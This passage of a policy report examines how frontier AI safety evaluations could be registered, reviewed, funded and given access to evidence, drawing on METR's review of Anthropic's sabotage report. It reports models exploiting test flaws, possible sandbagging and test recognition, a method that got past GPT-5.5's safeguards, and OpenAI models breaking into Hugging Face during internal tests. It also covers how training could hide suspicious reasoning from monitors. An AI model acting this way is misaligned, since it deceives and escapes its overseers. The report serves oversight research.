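The test plan starts with the threat because a model can pass a well-run test that measures the wrong thing. Reviewers who doubt that the tasks represent the danger should say so while the developer can still change the tasks.

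Elicitation gives a developer the most room to influence the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyberattack evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at 100 million. A developer could pass such a test by stopping early. The plan should fix a budget that a real attacker could afford, and the final report should describe the score as the model's performance at that budget, not as the limit of its ability.

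The scoring rules matter almost as much. From its raw test results, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and discounting those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. The correction made sense, but a developer arguing that its model is weak would welcome such a correction even if it didn't. Reviewers should therefore decide beforehand which successes won't count. OpenAI's playbook mostly asks evaluators to disclose such choices in their reports, which is useful but lets them choose after seeing the scores.

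The plan also needs a check that the test can detect the ability. PCI Registered Reports gives the example of a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth, which was already known to have life. For the network tasks, a skilled human or an older model with a known score could attempt a sample using the same software. If they fail at tasks they should manage, the test is probably broken, and a low score for the new model would not be good evidence that it lacks the ability.

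Some changes to a plan improve the study, so a rule against every change would do harm. Bennett and colleagues had planned to double-check 10% of their papers, but the first check revealed so much disagreement that they double-checked all 2,006. PCI lets authors make minor changes if they ask before they finish collecting data and later report what changed, when and why. Its editors consider whether the change would make selective reporting easier, and a substantial change sends the study back to the first stage. Reviewers of AI evaluations could use the same rules.

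Developers test their models throughout training, so they may know roughly how the final version will score. PCI grades studies on this problem from 6, where the data don't yet exist, down to 1, where the authors have seen the data but not run the planned analysis. It refuses any study whose authors already know the result. A developer should likewise declare which model versions it has tested on which tasks. If a nearly finished version has already attempted the 40 tasks, reviewers should draw new ones.

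The first stage typically adds several months to a scientific study. Few developers would wait that long, but they wouldn't have to if the review took place while the model was still in training. PCI offers a scheduled track in which authors send a short summary a couple of months before the full plan is ready. Reviewers can then reserve the time, and the service aims to finish the review in days. PCI also lets one approved plan cover several related studies. A developer could use one plan for a series of models if each report lists the results still missing.

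Publishing the plan early might reveal the tasks or help attackers. PCI lets authors keep an approved plan private for up to four years, and releases it when they submit the finished study or withdraw. It also publishes the reason for any withdrawal. When a developer abandons an evaluation, reviewers should likewise publish the plan and the reason, so that the developer can't quietly stop a test that was going badly. They may have to redact hazardous details from the plan.

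At the second stage, reviewers confirm that the developer followed the plan and then apply the decision rule. They should be free to report a flaw in the test after seeing the results, as long as they make the timing clear. The journals ban such late objections to protect authors from reviewers who dislike a result, but an undisclosed flaw in a safety test could expose the public to a dangerous model.

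Reviewers also need freedom to look for dangers that no plan anticipated. Chambers and Tzavella acknowledge that registered reports don't suit purely exploratory research, and much safety testing is exploratory. For example, experts at the AI Security Institute found one attack method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Unregistered findings like this should be able to overturn a pass but not a fail. A developer that thinks the registered test was faulty can register a better one.

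### Reporting the best of four results

The invented claim shows how much selective reporting can matter. The developer says that the model's success rate is below 20%, and it passes if the model solves at most 5 of 40 tasks. Suppose that the true rate is 25%, so the claim is false. If the model has the same chance on every task and the outcomes are independent, the probability of solving exactly k tasks is

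C(40, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75⁴⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 40. Adding the probabilities for 0 to 5 solved tasks gives the chance of a pass:

0.00001 + 0.00013 + 0.00087 + 0.00368 + 0.01135 + 0.02723 ≈ 0.043.

The model therefore passes a single test about 4.3% of the time. Suppose the developer runs four independent sets of 40 tasks and publishes only the lowest score. The model fails all four with probability 0.957⁴, or about 0.84, so the chance of at least one pass is about 16%. Readers would see one properly run test with a good result and have no way to know about the other three.

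A registered plan prevents this by naming one set as decisive or by requiring the developer to count all four. If all four count, the plan could allow at most 20 solved tasks out of 160, the same proportion as 5 out of 40. The table shows the chance that models of different ability would pass under each procedure.

| True success rate | One set of 40, at most 5 solved | Best of four sets | All 160 tasks, at most 20 solved |
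|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 99.8% | 88% |
| 20% | 16% | 51% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 4.3% | 16% | Less than 0.01% |

Even the honest single test is fairly lenient. A model with a true rate of exactly 20%, which already makes the claim false, passes about one time in six. A reviewer who did this calculation at the first stage could ask for a lower limit or more tasks. Lowering the limit to 3 out of 40 would cut that model's chance of passing to about 3%, but it would also fail more than half of the models with a true rate of 10%. Counting all 160 tasks would be better, because it catches more of the dangerous models and passes more of the safe ones.

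In real evaluations, repeated runs of the same 40 tasks tend to give similar scores, so choosing the most favorable run gains the developer less than the table suggests. If the four sets differ in difficulty, the developer can gain more by publishing the result from the hardest one. Registration doesn't help if the developer privately tries all four sets and then registers the one the model did worst on. To prevent that, the reviewers should hold the tasks and draw the 40 only after the developer has handed over the final model.

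### Late changes, leaked tasks and models that recognise tests

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so the plan should identify the exact version under test and list the changes that would require retesting, such as further training or a new set of tools. But retesting also gives developers repeated chances to pass. A developer that makes a small change after each failure and tries again, up to four times, has the same 16% chance of passing a model with a true rate of 25%.

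Reviewers can't simply forbid retests, because some changes are real repairs, like the one OpenAI made after SecureBio found a gap in its model's refusals. They can require the developer to explain what it fixed, use fresh tasks each time and publish every attempt. They can also set a stricter passing limit in advance. If the plan allows four attempts and the model passes an attempt by solving at most 3 of 40 tasks, the model with a true rate of 25% has only about a 2% chance of passing at least once.

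Tasks leak when they, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data or on websites that it can search during the test. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. In a test of dangerous ability, a leak usually makes the model look more capable than it is, which errs on the side of caution. In a test of safeguards, a developer that has seen the prompts can block them without blocking similar requests, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Secrecy therefore matters most for safeguard tests. The public plan for these tests could give the types and number of prompts, while the reviewers keep the prompts themselves private.

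Registration can't stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. A model that notices might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, looked for this in GPT-5.5 by leading the model to think that high scores might block its release or cause developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly. This is reassuring, but the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. In 52% of these runs, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison runs.

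People could reasonably disagree about whether 52% is enough to discredit a good result, so reviewers should decide before they see the figure. The plan could specify how they will look for signs that the model suspects a test, and what share of affected runs would make a pass inconclusive. Reviewers would need the model's written reasoning to apply such a rule, and OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to it in evaluations since GPT-5. A model might recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a low count can't prove that it was unaware.

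## Choosing the reviewers and how many to use

Experiments at medical journals suggest that a single expert misses most of the serious errors in a document, so a test plan or safety case needs several reviewers. They should differ from one another as well as from the developer's staff.

### How much a single reviewer misses

Godlee and colleagues (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Asking reviewers to sign their reports did not detectably change that number.

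*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers during the study, and each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. They most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

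Reviewers also miss unsupported conclusions. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an earlier experiment in which 68% of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript failed to notice that its results did not support its conclusions. This is worrying for AI safety claims, where the main thing to check is often whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Training helps only a little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, reports that in the *BMJ* trial trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7. According to ASAPbio, a group that promotes open publishing in the life sciences, the benefit had disappeared six months later. Emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist made little or no difference. Giving people a narrow job may work better. Chauvin and colleagues (2019) trained early-career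 researchers to check clinical trial reports with an online tool, who then detected inadequate reporting more often than the journals' usual reviewers did.

Reviewers of AI safety claims may do better than these figures suggest, because they spend much longer on the work. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, far more than a journal could expect from volunteers. But they may also do worse, because the planted errors were all in the paper, while the worst flaw in a safety claim may lie in evidence the developer left out. It is reasonable to plan on each reviewer finding 25% of the flaws, but nobody has measured the real rate for AI safety claims.

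### What AI reviewers add

AI systems read quickly and cheaply, so they could add readers to a small team. A more modest use is to give human reviewers feedback on their reviews, which Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly assigned about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR, a leading AI conference, to receive automated feedback. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time, though the sample came from reviewers who had accepted most of the suggestions. The tool mainly asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific, and its designers kept it from proposing new criticisms. The study therefore shows that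 AI can make reviews clearer, but not that it helps reviewers find more flaws.

Planted errors are a better test of that. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found nothing extra, but adding different models helped a lot. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

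The best system also made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many of the rest were correct. A human would have to sort through about 51 comments per paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran a similar test on astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The strongest systems caught 57–73% of the subtle errors, while two models tuned for reviewing that anyone can download and run caught less than 3% of all the errors. Reviewers who handle secret documents may prefer a model that runs on their own computers, but they should test it on planted errors first.

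AI reviewers can also spot real problems that people overlook. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to grade 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the issues that AI reviewers raised appeared in no human review. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, and they lost track of material spread across long files, which would be a serious weakness when reviewing a risk report with many supporting documents. Newer models may have improved in both respects.

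Kim and colleagues also found that criticisms overlapped in 21% of comparisons between AI reviewers, but only 3% of comparisons between human reviewers. Three AI reviewers therefore provide less than three independent opinions. A review team should use models from at least two companies, partly because a model made by the developer under review might share the developer's assumptions. The human reviewers should look especially carefully for what the document leaves out.

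### How many reviewers to appoint

Suppose each reviewer independently has a 25% chance of finding a given flaw. All n reviewers miss it with probability 0.75ⁿ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − 0.75ⁿ. For five reviewers, this is about 76%.

Real reviewers aren't independent. People with the same training look for the same flaws and accept the same assumptions, so when one misses a flaw, the others often do too. Suppose half the flaws are of a familiar kind, which each reviewer finds 45% of the time, and the other half are of a kind that all the reviewers tend to miss, which each finds only 5% of the time. Each reviewer still finds 25% of the flaws on average, but five reviewers together now find 95% of the familiar flaws and 23% of the others, or 59% overall.

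| Number of reviewers | Flaws found if reviewers are independent | Flaws found with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 49% |
| 5 | 76% | 59% |
| 10 | 94% | 70% |

Doubling the team from five to ten raises the share found from 59% to 70%. Replacing two of the original five with people who have the opposite strengths instead raises it to 80%. A claim about safeguards against biological misuse might need a virologist, someone who breaks AI safeguards professionally, a statistician and a safety engineer. Reviewers challenged Google DeepMind's argument about stealth using the CrowdStrike failure, an example from ordinary software operations rather than AI research.

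These figures also hold only if everyone reads the whole argument. If five reviewers divide a report into five parts, each part has only one reader, and the chance of finding a flaw in it falls back to 25%. Five reviewers from at least three fields is a sensible minimum for a single claim on which safe release depends. A full risk report needs a larger team, with several people reading each part.

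### Estimating how many flaws remain

A review team can estimate how many problems it has missed by comparing its members' lists of problems. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose that one reviewer lists 12 flaws, another lists 9, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that this person finds about half of the flaws there are. If the 9 flaws on the second list are half of the total, there are 18 in all. In general, the estimate is

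N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (12 × 9) / 6 = 18,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of flaws on both. Together the reviewers found 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 different flaws, so about three remain. With such short lists, chance alone could easily put the true total as high as 22.

The same reasoning can be used to check the planted-error studies. Kim and colleagues found that a human reviewer of the *Nature* papers raised 25.8% of the criticisms that another human had made. This suggests that each reviewer found about a quarter of the real issues, much as in those studies, although some of the criticisms were wrong or trivial.

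The method assumes that the reviewers worked independently on the same document and that every flaw was equally easy to find. If either assumption fails, the estimate is usually too low. When reviewers share a blind spot or talk before writing their lists, the lists overlap more than the method assumes, so the search looks more complete than it was. Suppose the document in the blind-spot example has 40 flaws. Each reviewer finds about 10, nearly all of the familiar kind, and about 4 appear on both lists. The formula gives 10 × 10 / 4 = 25, which is 15 too few.

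Other problems make the estimate too high. Reviewers who concentrate on different topics share few findings. False alarms lengthen the lists without adding much overlap, because two reviewers seldom make the same mistake. Failing to recognise that two comments describe the same flaw also reduces the measured overlap. In the first example, missing one match, such as "weak elicitation" and "too few attempts", would lower the overlap from 6 to 5 and raise the estimate to about 22.

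Reviewers should therefore write their lists separately, and an editor should remove false alarms and match duplicates before applying the formula. If the reviewers have similar backgrounds, the estimate is best read as a minimum. The organiser could appoint another reviewer, preferably from a different field, whenever the estimate implies that more than a tenth of the flaws have been missed. In the first example, the estimated share is a sixth. The estimate doesn't show how serious the missing flaws are, and a single one could defeat the safety claim.

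### Who runs and funds evaluations now

Adding reviewers won't help much if they all have the same reason to be lenient. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to its funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Different developers used the same few outside evaluators, and some of those evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

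These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, and a count of evaluations doesn't show how much each one influenced a release. Running most tests in-house is also reasonable, since developers test continually during training. The concentration of outside funding is more concerning, because even funders who never interfere may favor people who worry about the same risks. That would create a shared blind spot that extra reviewers can't fix.

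### The pollution audits in Gujarat

A randomised trial in Gujarat, India, shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants required to have pollution audits. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

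For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, they also tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

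The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial doesn't show which one mattered most. The setting also differs from AI, where there is no comparable evidence that outside evaluators invent results. But AI evaluators who depend on developers for contracts have a similar incentive to please them. The Illinois rule on auditors' fees doesn't remove that incentive, because the developer still chooses the auditor, who may want to be rehired the next year.

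The trial's approach applies best to claims that someone can measure again. A second team could rerun a random sample of the tasks in a registered evaluation, using the same model and budget, and the organiser could publish any large differences in the results. A judgement that overall risk is "low" can't be checked by repeating a measurement, though a second team could still review the same evidence separately. Random assignment is also harder in AI because so few organisations are qualified. An evaluator that expects to review the same developer every few months has a reason to keep it happy, no matter who makes the assignment.

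### Ways to pay reviewers

Credit ratings show what can go wrong when the company under review pays the reviewer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could try another, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Still, direct payment lets the developer arrange a review quickly, and the party that creates the risk bears the cost.

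A compulsory pooled fund keeps the second advantage and stops the developer from choosing its reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues propose one for independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set requirements. The law would require companies to pay into the fund, and a separate administrator would choose among qualified bidders, judging their test plans and expertise before considering price. The administrator would pay reviewers as they completed agreed stages of the work. A company could object to a reviewer for a documented conflict or lack of skill, but could not pick a replacement. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations that might benefit from such a fund, but the proposal closely matches what worked in Gujarat.

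American drug regulation provides a precedent. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but they don't choose the reviewers. The fees that public companies pay to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board are a weaker precedent, because they fund the supervision of auditors while each company still hires its own auditor.

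A voluntary fund is easier to start. *Tech Policy Press*'s "A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI" suggests that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. Meta set up a similar fund on its own for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove users' posts. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. If developers can stop paying into a fund, they keep some of the influence over reviewers that the fund was meant to remove.

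Philanthropy has paid for much of the early work, and it lets evaluators turn down developers' money. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic funding unpredictable and too small for the task. Donors can also have interests of their own. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht notes that many prominent evaluators share funders with groups that lobby for laws requiring evaluations, which gives opponents an easy criticism to make.

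Governments can pay reviewers for many years and give them legal powers. But they can cut budgets, respond to political pressure and struggle to match the industry's salaries. Public money also doesn't guarantee access to models, which the British institute had trouble getting in September.

A bounty pays anyone who finds a genuine error. It could attract people no organiser would think to appoint, so it is a good way to look for shared blind spots. But it pays nothing for carefully confirming that a claim is sound, and it rewards people for finding easy flaws or splitting one flaw into several. Kalkar and colleagues argue that verification organisations should not earn more for finding more failures. Paying for accuracy avoids this problem because exaggerated faults are inaccurate too. Bounties therefore work better as an addition to an appointed team, as long as someone other than the developer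 decides which errors are genuine.

| Who pays | Who usually picks the reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Quick to arrange | Reviewers want to be hired again |
| Compulsory pooled fund | An independent administrator | Separates payment from choice | Needs a law and a new institution |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator and its donors | No need for developers' money | Few donors, with views and interests of their own |
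| Government | A public agency | Can come with legal powers | Exposed to politics and low salaries |
| Bounties | Anyone can take part | Reaches unexpected experts | Rewards the number of faults, not a balanced judgement |

A compulsory pooled fund is the best choice for the claims that safe release depends on, but American states have so far made more progress on licensing. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, lets organisations apply for official status as verifiers but doesn't require any developer to use them. Connecticut has a pilot for up to five such organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits. That gives companies another reason to look for a lenient verifier, so a state that offers this benefit should also control who chooses the verifier.

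### Reviewers the developer knows and reviewers it didn't pick

Developers have good reasons to want reviewers they know. Frontier models can mislead an inexperienced tester, for example by behaving well only because they recognise a test, and Anthropic requires reviewers to understand such problems. Returning reviewers also need less time to learn how the company works, and the company has seen whether they keep secrets. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited about 30 AI companies. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), he argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because a role without a counterpart "can't be audited".

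Few people meet that standard. Brundage and colleagues describe the field as a handful of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, plus a few government agencies. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on November 16, 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, so a blind spot at METR could affect the scrutiny of two leading developers.

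Critics think these evaluators are too close to the companies and to one another. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) points to staff who move between AI companies, funders and evaluators, and to the money many evaluators receive from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that shared social circles and ideas about risk could create a "monoculture". Embedded assessments may bring evaluators and company staff even closer. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

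The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that frontier companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. It also asks companies to use several evaluators with different views and to let them explain where they disagree. Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the employment check in the forum's more detailed standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current review.

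These ties could bias evaluators, but they are not evidence that evaluators have softened their findings. METR criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report even though the two organisations work together closely. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient, but one who entered the field out of fear of AI catastrophe may be too ready to find danger. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have faced attacks over their links to effective altruism. A team that includes people from outside both the industry and the movement would guard against both biases.

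The developers' arguments support choosing expert reviewers, but the developer doesn't have to be the one who chooses them. An outside body could keep a list of qualified people and appoint the team, including one or two who already know the developer's systems and at least two who have never worked with the developer. The body should exclude anyone who holds shares in the developer, sells it other services or is discussing a job there. Older ties are too common in such a small field to ban completely, so reviewers should disclose them publicly.

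The outside body can also widen the pool to include statisticians, safety engineers and security testers, who can check large parts of a safety case without having built a frontier model. Since short training courses do so little, the body should test candidates instead of relying on certificates. Kalkar and colleagues recommend tests like those in forensic laboratories, which can slip simulated cases into an examiner's routine work. The body could similarly plant known errors in an old safety case and record which ones each candidate finds. It could then appoint the group that together finds the most errors, which may not be the candidates with the highest individual scores.

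## Giving reviewers the evidence behind the claim

Even a strong review team can't say much about a safety claim if it sees only the developer's finished document. Developers have so far given outsiders five levels of access: public documents, unredacted documents, answers from staff, the model itself, and an assessment embedded in the company. The right level depends on the claim, because evidence that settles one kind of claim may be useless for another.

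### What reviewers can check at each level

Reviewers who have only public documents can check whether an argument's premises support its conclusion and whether the document contains the evidence it cites. Outsiders found an unsupported step in Google DeepMind's safety case this way. Such reviewers can't tell whether the reported results are accurate or whether the developer left out unfavourable ones.

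Unredacted documents let reviewers judge claims that depend on confidential facts, such as how closely a new model resembles an older one that passed its tests. But reviewers still rely on the developer's account of those facts.

Written answers and interviews suit claims about practice, such as how staff trained the model or who reads a monitoring system's alerts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that staff often know things that are not written down, although they may censor themselves in front of outsiders.

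Model access lets reviewers run their own tests instead of trusting the developer's scores. This works well for checking claims about what a model can do and what its safeguards block. With the simplest access, reviewers send prompts and read the replies. With deeper access, they can inspect the model's internal calculations, or test a version without safeguards to see how much harm would be possible if the safeguards failed.

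Tests of a finished model reveal little about its earlier development. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. A model's behaviour can also change during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A reviewer who sees only the final model can't tell when such a change began or what caused it.

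In an embedded assessment, reviewers also get access to live systems and training records, and daily contact with staff. They need this to check claims about how a developer uses its own models, such as a claim that its monitoring would catch an AI agent sabotaging the developer's research.

### The evidence for five kinds of claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues list the evidence reviewers need for five common types of safety claim and what developers typically withhold. The last column of the table adds the lowest level of access that would normally supply the evidence.

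| Claim | Evidence needed | What is usually missing | Lowest adequate access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging method, scoring rubric, model version | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold | Model access |
| Training cut toxic outputs by 80% | Training settings, the system that scored answers during training, the test software, the model before this training | The scoring system and the test software | Embedded assessment |
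| Outside testers found no significant help with weapons of mass destruction | Test protocol, threshold and the reason for it, range of tests | Protocol and reason for the threshold | Unredacted documents |
| The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreak prompts, the written principles used in training, rubric, model version | Prompts and rubric | Model access |
| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, methods, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and any independent testers | Unredacted documents and staff answers |

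Other evidence is sometimes more useful to request than model access. A reviewer could spend weeks testing whether a model helps with weapons and still not know whether the developer's threshold makes sense, because the reason for it is only in a document or in somebody's head.

Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote their proposal for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but its main rule would work for risk reports too. Developers would publish the evidence for their claims by default. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panwould examine the evidence, and the public would get a summary and the reasons for the secrecy. A developer could withhold evidence even from the panel, but it could then only mention the claim, not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

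### How much confidence the access supports

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels combine access with time and method. Auditors take less on trust at each higher level. The costs in the table are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; model access, some internal information, written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
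| 2: moderate | Months; some model internals, unredacted safety cases, samples of logs, interviews across teams | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years; full model internals, any system and all relevant staff | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
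| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought only level 1 was achievable. They expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of that year and thought the other two levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

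The most sensitive item reviewers see doesn't determine the level their review reaches. A team may read an unredacted safety case, which belongs to level 2, but if it takes most of the developer's answers on trust, its conclusion deserves only limited confidence. Reviewers should therefore state the level they reached along with their verdict.

### METR's questions about sabotage

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how a reviewer obtained evidence. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. On August 20, 2025, it gave a small METR team the unredacted draft report, with its planned redactions marked, and opened a shared channel for questions. It also shared a critique by its own stress-testing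 team and let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist: a list of assumptions on which METR expected its verdict to depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. The assumptions included these:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly hide a dangerous ability.
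- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, at any point in training.
- Training had not directly rewarded or punished what the model wrote in its reasoning.
- METR's access was good enough to match the best performance that Anthropic had seen.
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential.

The last item makes it harder for a developer to excuse an omission by saying that nobody asked. METR also asked that Anthropic's employees be able to read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR could not publish the answers.

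METR had further questions on five subjects. It asked for evidence that Anthropic's monitors were accurate, and for details of a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. It also asked how Anthropic had calculated the growth in computing power between models, how far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic responded on all five, but METR could not directly verify the computing figures.

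METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it finished the review, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

A single interview is weak evidence. If one in ten of the relevant employees knows about a serious error in the answers and would mention it, one randomly chosen interview has a 10% chance of revealing the error, while ten have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Volunteers aren't a random sample, since the people with the most to say may be the least willing to come forward. The terms of a review should set a minimum number of interviews and let the reviewers choose whom to approach from a staff list.

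### The answer that Anthropic revised

Many safety arguments rely on people or software reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. If training punishes a model for writing suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them without changing what it does. The reasoning would then look reassuring whether or not the model was safe.

Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put only negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because the models' abilities were so limited, but it was less confident than Anthropic that hidden goals would show up in the model's reasoning.

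There is no sign that Anthropic tried to mislead METR, since it found the problem and disclosed it. More likely, somebody answered in good faith before anyone had looked closely. This is a serious weakness of self-reported answers, because staff fill in a checklist with what they believe, and interviewing colleagues who share a mistaken belief will only confirm it. A better checklist would have the developer explain how it knows each answer, including which records staff searched and which they didn't. Reviewers should then ask to see the records behind the answers that matter most to their verdict.

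We can't infer from this case how often such answers are wrong, because METR followed up on the points it thought most important and the public can't compare the remaining answers with anything.

### Marking what the public can't see

Anthropic redacted passages from the public version of the sabotage report, citing its usual two reasons, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. It asked METR to judge the redactions by four tests.

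Scope concerns what kind of material the developer removed and how much. METR found the cuts relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Justification concerns whether the public reasons for the cuts are sound, and METR agreed that the removed passages matched those reasons. For balance, METR weighed Anthropic's legitimate interest in secrecy against the public's interest in openness, and thought that publishing the details would have brought little benefit or done harm.

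The last test is materiality, or whether the hidden text bears on the reviewer's disagreements with the report. METR judged only two cuts material to its assessment, the estimates of computing power and the details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It asked Anthropic to summarise them, and the final public version states that METR received this information. Readers need to know when a cut removes the fact on which a conclusion depends, which can happen even when the cut is short, honestly explained and reasonable.

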